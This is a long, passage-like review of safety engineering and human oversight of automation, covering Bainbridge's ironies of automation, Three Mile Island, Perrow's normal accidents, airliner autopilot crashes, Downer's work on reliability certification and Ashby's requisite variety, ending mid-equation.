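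Some AI companies now offer learning modes that explain the code or leave parts of it for the user to write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, nobody has tested whether these modes close the gap in understanding. Amazon instead required two reviewers, formal documentation and approval for every change to about 335 critical systems over a 90-day period. Naur's examples suggest that the second reviewer will help more than the documents, if that reviewer already knows the system.

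## What happens when operators do not understand the machine they run?

Operators can usually run a machine they don't understand as long as it behaves normally. When something fails, they have to work out what is wrong, often within minutes and from instruments meant for ordinary conditions. They tend to settle on a familiar explanation, and if it is wrong, their actions can make the failure worse. Automation makes this harder because it gives operators less to do with the machine, and so fewer chances to learn how it works.

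### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to. The operators are left with the rest, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

An operator who takes over a process needs skill in handling it. An experienced operator brings it smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots one way and then the other. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for several years may handle the process like a novice. She may also be unable to tell whether the swings on her display come from a fault or from her own corrections.

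An operator also needs to know how the process behaves, which people learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have this knowledge.

Suppose a plant has an emergency that requires manual control once every ten years, and five crews share the shifts. The average operator will face such an emergency once in 50 years, which is longer than a career. If engineers make the automation twice as reliable, the interval becomes 100 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

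Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has not had that preparation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. And if managers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

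Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process can fail. If it takes several minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening and shut the process down. If it takes seconds, the response has to be automatic, and a plant whose failure would be unacceptable should not be built unless that response can be made reliable. For failures in between, operators can use actions they have practised many times in a realistic simulator, but only if somebody foresaw that type of failure. To keep up operators' skills, she suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

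*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed the problem three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling.

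No instrument measured the depth of water around the fuel, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit to keep the circuit's pressure steady. A relief valve on top of this tank opened to let out excess pressure and then failed to close.

| Time after the pumps stopped | What the operators saw | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve's light went out, so the valve seemed to be shut. | The light showed only that the power used to open the valve was off. The valve had stuck open. |
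| 14 seconds | Emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. | Closed valves kept their water out. Two lights showed this, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. |
| From 48 seconds | The level in the pressuriser was rising, so the reactor seemed to have plenty of water. | At first, pumps were adding water faster than it escaped. After 5½ minutes, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. |
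| First two hours | The drain pipe from the relief valve was at about 230°F. They blamed leftover heat and a leak they already knew about. | The pipe reached 285°F because coolant was still pouring through it. |
| 11 to 39 minutes | Water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, and nobody knew where it came from. | It came from the relief valve, through an overflowing drain tank. |
| 1 hour to 1 hour 41 minutes | The main coolant pumps were shaking badly, so the operators switched them off to protect them. | They were shaking because they were pumping steam as well as water. Switching them off stopped the forced flow through the core. |

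The situation in the third row led to the most damaging decision. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Emergency pumps had automatically begun to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators saw the pressuriser level rising and cut the flow to less than 100. Over the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. At full flow, the pumps would have added water about three times as fast as it was escaping.

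More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

At 6:22 a.m. someone finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but over half of the core melted. It isn't certain that anyone had worked out the cause. Some accounts credit a newcomer who looked at the problem afresh, but one operator testified that they closed the valve because they couldn't think of anything else to do.

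The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but didn't regard their error as the fundamental cause. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that the decision became an error only in retrospect. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity, and the operators found the fault before it did any damage.

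An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo recommending a warning to other plants. The memo was still going around the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened, partly because some of the company's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressuriser. After the accident, the company quickly sent out new instructions. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them several months later, and the company revised them to be closer to the old ones. Even the experts, with plenty of time, found it hard to write a rule that was right for every kind of leak.

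### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow based a general theory on Three Mile Island. He claimed that some accidents are "normal", meaning that the way a system is built makes them inevitable, though they may be very rare. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two system properties that produce them.

A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways people don't expect. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up somewhere else. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A system has *tight coupling* if it has little slack. The steps can't wait or change order, and there are few substitutes when something breaks. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or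 30 in some other makers' designs.

People can often cope with a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, someone else can take the class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it is failing even if they can't stop it. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its failures are hard to understand and operators have little time to work them out.

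The number of possible combinations shows why designers can't predict every such accident. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. The plant had one or two thousand valves. Even with 1,000, the number of ways to choose four that might be in the wrong position together is

$$\binom{1000}{4}=\frac{1000\times 999\times 998\times 997}{24}\approx 4.1\times 10^{10},$$

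or about 41 billion. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the ones that aren't. An operator who has to diagnose the failure starts from the same enormous set of possibilities, and some of her instruments may be wrong too.

Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, since tightly coupled systems need quick decisions from the centre, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate. He doubted that an organisation could do both, and concluded that people should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems whose failure could kill hundreds.

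Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He excluded the Challenger space shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that even Perrow's main example does not fit the theory, and blames management failures instead. The memo circulated at Babcock & Wilcox supports this view, although it would have helped the operators only if they had realised which kind of accident they were in.

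### Can good organisations prevent these accidents?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They argued that an organisation can avoid the accidents Perrow described if it trains constantly, treats small failures as warnings and lets the people who know the work best make decisions in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

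*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects to both sides. Perrow rated whole industries as complex or tightly coupled, but his ratings don't match their accident records. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the riskiest, yet no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as much simpler, has killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of the ratings from the accidents they were supposed to explain. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but point out that engineers choose how much of each to build in. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

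They argue, against La Porte and Roberts, that studying only safe organisations can't show which of their habits made them safe. They also think the sailor's authority to abort a landing works because aborting at sea is almost always safe. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft he can't see, taking off from another runway.

The most important objection is that people in these organisations understood their technology. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that they "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The technology also changed slowly enough for them to learn it. Their success is therefore good evidence that people can control a dangerous system they understand, but little evidence about whether they can control one that nobody fully understands.

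Leveson and colleagues also criticise both sides for assuming that accidents begin with a failure. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so an operator looking for a broken part in such a system won't find one.

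### Pilots and their autopilots

Airline pilots have difficulty with automation even though they are highly trained. A modern airliner has a flight management system, a computer that can follow a planned route, climb, descend and control speed. It has many modes, and the same control can do different things in different modes. When airlines first introduced automated flight controls, the researcher Earl Wiener found that pilots wanted to know what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

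Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined pilots' reports from ordinary flights with an experiment that tested pilots' knowledge of the system. Training and experience had made pilots good at standard tasks. But even pilots with considerable experience did not fully understand how the system worked, and in some situations they lost track of what it was doing. Sarter and Woods partly blamed displays that hid the system's behaviour.

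A later report on automated cockpits, described by the journalist David Learmount, reached a similar conclusion. Most pilots said they had learned to use the automation mainly on the job, and that it took about a year of airline flying to become competent. The report mentions the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, in which a pilot tried to overpower the autopilot. He was pushing the nose down while the autopilot was adjusting the tail to bring it up.

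In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people take over from automation. Participants chose driving routes with help from a computer that sometimes only gave advice and sometimes made the decision itself. When the computer failed, people who had been leaving every decision to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had stayed involved in the decisions did better, which suggests that watching passively was the main problem.

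In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested which flying skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decline, but in this small group the thinking skills had declined more than the handling skills. Occasional manual flying may therefore not be enough to maintain pilots' skills if the computer still does the navigating.

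### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot at the controls raised it instead. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

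The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. The co-pilot then briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, but this brought the warning back, and raising the nose silenced it again. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators' final report (2012) noted that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

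On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation acted without the pilots' knowledge. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing did not mention it in its instructions to pilots.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. In response, the flight-control software MCAS, which the pilots didn't know about, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept bringing it back up, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter MCAS strongly enough. The aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor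 that moved the tail and reached their destination. They also had an extra pilot in the cockpit who, with no controls to manage, was free to watch.

Boeing then told airlines that if this happened, pilots should switch off the motor that adjusts the tail. On 10 March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX faced a similar sensor fault and switched off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't adjust the tail by turning a wheel in the cockpit. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

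Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the tail and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other warnings a faulty sensor sets off. On both flights, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

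### Knowledge, displays and time

The Lion Air captain lacked knowledge that Boeing could have given him in a paragraph. A manual and some simulator practice are the right remedy for that, though the previous evening's crew showed that people can sometimes stop a failure without knowing its cause.

At Three Mile Island, better-trained operators might have remembered that the relief valve's light showed only whether the valve had power, but an indicator of its actual position would have shown them at once that it was open. Training is an even weaker remedy for the stall warning on Air France 447, because pilots would have to learn that when the warning stops, the situation may have become worse, so it makes more sense to change the warning.

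The Ethiopian crew knew about the fault and began the right procedure, but had too little time to complete it. More facts or better displays would have helped only if they had led the crew to act sooner. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes give pilots time to think even if they misunderstand what is happening.

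A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Extra alarms give operators more to interpret in the same few minutes, and extra warnings give them more to remember. In Perrow's time, American nuclear plants sent about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year to their regulator, which had no workable system for analysing them. Operators could hardly have remembered them all and picked out the right one in an emergency.

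Sometimes the missing knowledge isn't in any report, because some accidents happen when a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false, as Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster*.

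## Can engineers know that a complex machine is safe before it enters service?

Engineers can't show by testing alone that a complex machine will almost never fail, because the tests would take far too long. They can predict its reliability fairly well if it closely resembles older machines that have been in service for many years. The sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that airliners meet this condition and nuclear reactors don't, although regulators appear to assess both the same way.

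### Testing for a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. For any system whose failure could cause a crash, the FAA expects a mean time to failure of more than a billion flight-hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish the figure by running one unit until it breaks. Running a thousand units at once would still take 114 years.

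Even a billion hours of testing without a failure would be weak evidence that a part's mean time to failure is at least a billion hours. If a part fails at random and $M$ is its mean time to failure, it has a probability of $e^{-t/M}$ of running for a time $t$ without failing. A part with a mean of only 500 million hours would therefore have a 14% chance of surviving a billion. A more realistic test, with ten units running for a year, gives 87,600 hours of operation. If none of them fails, engineers can be 95% confident that the mean is above about 29,000 hours, which is less than a thirty-thousandth of the billion they need.

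Software is no easier to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a possible shortcut, which was to measure how fast a program improves as programmers remove bugs and project the trend forward. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after a few corrections. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight down to one in a billion. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

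These figures assume a flight-control computer that takes in new data ten times a second. If a system receives only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For most critical software, Littlewood still seems right to conclude, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is fairly modest.

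### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers get from modest test results to a billion hours through redundancy, which means including a spare part that can do the work if another fails. Suppose that each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a certain period, and that their failures are independent. The chance that both fail is

$$p^2 = (10^{-4})^2 = 10^{-8},$$

or 1 in 100 million. A laboratory can establish the 1 in 10,000, and multiplication supplies the rest.

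The result depends heavily on independence. Let $\beta$ be the share of a part's failures whose cause also disables the other part. The chance of losing both is then

$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2.$$

If $\beta$ is 1%, this comes to about 1 in a million, a hundred times worse. Shared failures account for nearly all of it, so adding more spares hardly helps. With three independent parts the figure would be 1 in a trillion, but if the shared causes disable all three, it stays at about 1 in a million.

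*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which redundant parts failed together. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The aircraft glided out of the ash, and the crew restarted the engines. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down, and so did its backup, which was running identical software. In another case, mechanics serviced all three engines of a Lockheed airliner and left the same oil seals out of each one.

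Engineers try to avoid shared failures by making the spares different. For example, an aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments suggest that such variety makes systems safer than identical spares do, but less safe than full independence would. Designers of different systems often make the same assumptions about what conditions are normal. If several teams design engines to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan may wreck any of those engines.

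Engineers also cannot easily measure how often parts fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours, two of which fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

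N-version programming relies on separately written versions of a program failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 such versions on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Researchers have disputed the details, but others have obtained similar results. Such an experiment works only with rather unreliable programs, because very reliable ones would produce no joint failures to count.

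A spare can also add its own danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four, the aircraft will almost never lose all its power, but it has twice as many engines that might explode, and the chance of disaster rises to 3.9%. Boeing used a similar argument, with far smaller probabilities, to defend giving its 777 only two engines.

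### The problem of relevance

All these calculations start from test results, and a test is useful only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter. It is hard to know whether a test does so, a difficulty philosophers call the *problem of relevance*.

To find out whether a jet engine can survive a collision with birds, the FAA has it run at full power while a cannon fires dead birds into it. The birds are freshly killed, because frozen ones lose moisture when they thaw. Engineers still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast. They can settle some of these questions with more experiments, but those will also differ from real flight in some ways.

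Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* why tests cannot fully establish that a complex machine is safe before it enters service. Testers can control only a limited number of conditions, but an unlimited number might matter. They choose which ones to include using a theory of how the machine works, and that theory may be wrong in the same way as the design. For example, the engineers who designed the flood defences at the Fukushima nuclear plant underestimated how large an earthquake, and therefore a tsunami, could strike the coast. The regulators' models contained the same error, so their assessment could not reveal it.

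### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the cabin roof and upper walls tore off a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet with 95 people on board. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the plane, and she died. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, opening a small flap of skin that would let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, the longest Boeing thought a broken engine blade would cause. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times to imitate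 the stress of repeated flights, more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha aircraft had made, and found no major cracks.

However, Boeing's test fuselage was new, with well-bonded joints, and stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its life in warm, salty air. The glue that held its overlapping sheets of metal together had partly failed, so salt water got in and the rivets had to carry a load meant for the glue. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets and then suddenly joined into one crack, too long for the tear straps to stop.

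Downer uses the term *epistemic accident* for an accident that happens because an engineering assumption proves false, although people had good reasons to believe it. He now calls these "rational accidents", which is also the title of his book. They differ from Perrow's normal accidents, in which several minor faults combine in a way that will probably never recur, because a false belief goes on causing accidents until someone corrects it. For example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean, in January and April 1954, before investigators discovered that stress was building up at the corners of the windows.

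The official investigation put more blame on people. According to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the probable cause was the airline's failure to find the damage during maintenance. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* lists many warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970. By 1987 they had also found cracks, and Boeing advised them to inspect all the joints. But the FAA required inspections of only the two joints where cracks seemed most likely, and the joint that failed was not one of them. After the accident, inspectors found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost all of Aloha's 737s.

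Downer replies that warnings look clear only in hindsight, because every working machine has many small defects. This is only partly convincing. The belief that tear straps would stop any crack fits his definition well. It did further harm by leading engineers to think that damage to the skin would be obvious, so they left the skin out of a special inspection programme. But mechanics didn't have to doubt the tear straps to see that popped rivets needed attention.

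Downer accepts that people may dispute the example but says his argument doesn't depend on it. If even the best-supported beliefs can be false, and false beliefs sometimes cause accidents, then some epistemic accidents must occur. That seems right, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are. He also acknowledges that companies could use the idea to escape blame for ordinary negligence.

### Why airliners are so reliable anyway

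New airliners have nearly always been about as reliable in service as the FAA predicted, which is surprising if tests and calculations are this uncertain. By one calculation from the 1990s, a person who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

Downer argues that the FAA actually bases its predictions on how earlier airliners have performed, not on tests. It checks that the changes in a new airliner are unlikely to make it worse, then expects it to be about as reliable as the earlier ones. Armies judge rifles in much the same way, by counting how often they have jammed.

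This works because airliners change slowly. Manufacturers knew that electronic flight controls and composite materials would save weight and fuel, but they waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. A long record is essential. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly ten hours a day, they build up about 18 million hours a year and would need some 55 years to reach a billion hours. To get there sooner, engineers have to combine the records of several types, which are relevant only if the designs are similar.

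Airliners have become much safer because the industry investigates its failures and corrects their causes, though good predictions would be possible without that improvement. Investigators have spent years searching the sea floor for wreckage. Boeing collects what it learns in a volume, *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new aircraft. Many of the lessons are very specific, such as how metal cracks around a certain arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, so they remain useful only while designers keep using the same features.

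### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde entered service in 1976 and had one fatal crash in 27 years. That record is not evidence of exceptional safety, because Concorde flew so little. Only 14 of the aircraft carried passengers, and they made some tens of thousands of flights, while the most common airliners made tens of millions. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets, but a single crash can't support a precise figure, since chance alone might have produced none or three.

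Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, so it needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a steep landing angle. Lessons from ordinary jets often didn't apply to it, and it flew too little for engineers to learn much from its own record. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* reports that in July 2000 a strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a series of failures that killed 113 people. Concorde's tyres had already burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981, according to Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor*. Those bursts gave some warning, but a larger fleet would have shown sooner how dangerous a burst tyre could be.

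Engineers have even less operating experience with nuclear reactors. The world had about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run continuously for 55 years, they would have accumulated about 190 million hours, far short of a billion. Reactors also vary greatly. Some use ordinary water for cooling and others use gas, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as floods and earthquakes.

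After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that these accidents revealed little about other reactors because the designs were different. Downer points out that by the same reasoning, one reactor's good record reveals little about the others. Regulators therefore have to predict reactors' reliability from tests and models, which the FAA only appears to do for airliners.

Experience can still show that reactors are less reliable than predicted. Estimates of the historical rate of serious meltdowns range from one in 1,300 to one in 3,600 reactor-years. At one in 3,000, a world with 400 reactors would have a meltdown about every seven or eight years.

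### Does engineering need certainty?

Vincenti, who studied the propeller tests at Stanford, thinks philosophical doubts about testing rarely matter to engineers, because engineers want useful designs and can leave the search for truth to others. The historian Edward Constant agrees, and observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time".

Downer accepts this for most technology. A propeller designer whose figures are 2% out will still have a usable propeller. But saying that a reactor will almost never melt down means claiming near certainty about rare events, so a small doubt about the tests can matter more than everything the tests have shown. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes this as a "march of nines". If a system may fail once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand the conditions that arise about that often.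 To add another nine to its reliability, from 99.99% to 99.999%, they must also understand conditions that arise once in 100,000 hours, which they are less likely to have thought of.

Constant and Downer disagree less than it first appears. Constant also described how engineers improve their designs by learning from failures, and Downer uses this idea to explain why airliners are safe. Both accept that practice can make up for imperfect theory, but Downer adds that this takes a great deal of practice with nearly the same machine, and that people have to accept the failures along the way.

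### When designs change quickly

A technology that changes quickly can't build up a long operating record. Each new design makes the previous record less relevant, and a fault that appears once in a million hours may not show up before the design is replaced. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that new technology also changes how accidents happen, so investigators may need new ways of explaining them.

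Slow change also has a drawback, because a safe design can keep a better one from being adopted. An airliner with its wings and body in a single shape, like the B-2 bomber, might be faster and burn less fuel. But its manufacturer would have to give up much of what the industry has learned over about seventy years, and passengers would bear the risk while engineers learned again.

It is also hard to say when a design has changed significantly. Regulators examine a new aircraft more closely than a minor modification of an old one, but no rule can define "minor" exactly. Companies save a lot of money if regulators accept a change as minor, so safety depends partly on whether managers are willing to be cautious when no rule requires it. Downer fears that Boeing has become less willing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts that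 should have held it, a mistake that could have been prevented without understanding rare events.

Downer recommends planning for failure when machines can't build up a long service record before they put people at risk. In the 1950s, American studies of reactor safety examined the effects of a major accident. Officials largely stopped studying those effects after 1975, because a new study had calculated that such accidents were too unlikely to matter. At the time of the Fukushima accident, the US regulator's models of fallout extended only 50 miles from a plant. Governments could prepare evacuations for a large release of radiation and stop operators from building several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the rest.

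## Does controlling a system require a model of it?

A controller doesn't always need a model of the system it controls. A thermostat keeps a room warm with almost none, and Watt's governor held engines at a steady speed long before anyone had a sound theory of heat. Several well-known theorems that seem to prove otherwise require less than their names suggest. In some of them, the "model" can be a single stored number, or even a constant. A controller needs a fuller model when it must act before an error occurs instead of correcting it afterward.

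In control theory, a regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep its outcomes steady, and a disturbance is anything that would otherwise change them.

### How many responses a regulator needs

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby looked for limits that apply to every regulator, whatever it is made of. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats regulation as a game. A disturbance arrives, the regulator chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. He assumes that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, as in this table with six disturbances and two responses:

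| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | a | b | c | d | e | f |
| Response B | d | e | f | a | b | c |

Each response produces outcome a for only one disturbance, so two responses can produce it for at most two. The same is true of every other outcome, so six disturbances leave at least three outcomes. A regulator can reach this minimum by answering the first three disturbances with A and the last three with B, which gives only a, b and c. With $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, there are always at least $r/c$ outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and usually wrote it with logarithms:

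$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

Here $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. In bits, the example gives $2.58 - 1 = 1.58$, which is the logarithm of three.

This law is a fact about tables, so no invention can break it, but engineers can often avoid its assumption. If a response gives the same outcome for up to $k$ different disturbances, the minimum falls to $r/(ck)$. Thick insulation does this for a room, and a shell does it for a tortoise, since many different blows have the same negligible effect on the animal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects a popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium has only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment.

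An off switch gives the same response to every fault, which is enough if that response brings the system to a safe stop whatever has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, shutting down the reactor wasn't enough, because the fuel still needed cooling afterward.

The law limits a regulator's speed as well. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That makes

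$$\frac{\log_2 9}{5} + \log_2 50 \approx 6.3\ \text{bits per second}.$$

If gusts, traffic and shoals together vary faster than this, and nothing else dampens their effect, the crew can't fully counter them, however well they understand the sea.

Ashby also noticed that a good regulator keeps disturbances from showing in the outcome. For example, someone choosing between two heated water-baths should buy the one whose temperature record doesn't show when cold water was added. This explains Bainbridge's worry that an automatic controller can conceal a growing fault. The better the controller holds the outcome steady, the less an operator who watches only the outcome can learn about what is going wrong.

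### The good regulator theorem

Nothing so far requires a model, because a regulator could use a list with one response for each disturbance. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model is necessary.

They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which expresses how unpredictable they are. If outcome $z$ has probability $p(z)$, the entropy in bits is

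$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

The entropy of the outcome is zero if one outcome is certain and 1.58 bits if three outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator makes this entropy lower. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action $h(s)$ when the system is in state $s$.

The proof assumes that the state and the action together determine the outcome. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. We could then make it take the action that leads to the more common outcome more often. This would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower their entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal. Every action an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing among these actions at random has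 no benefit, and the simplest regulator always takes the same one.

For example, let the states and the actions both be 0, 1 and 2, with all three states equally likely, and let the outcome be

$$z = (s + r) \bmod 3,$$

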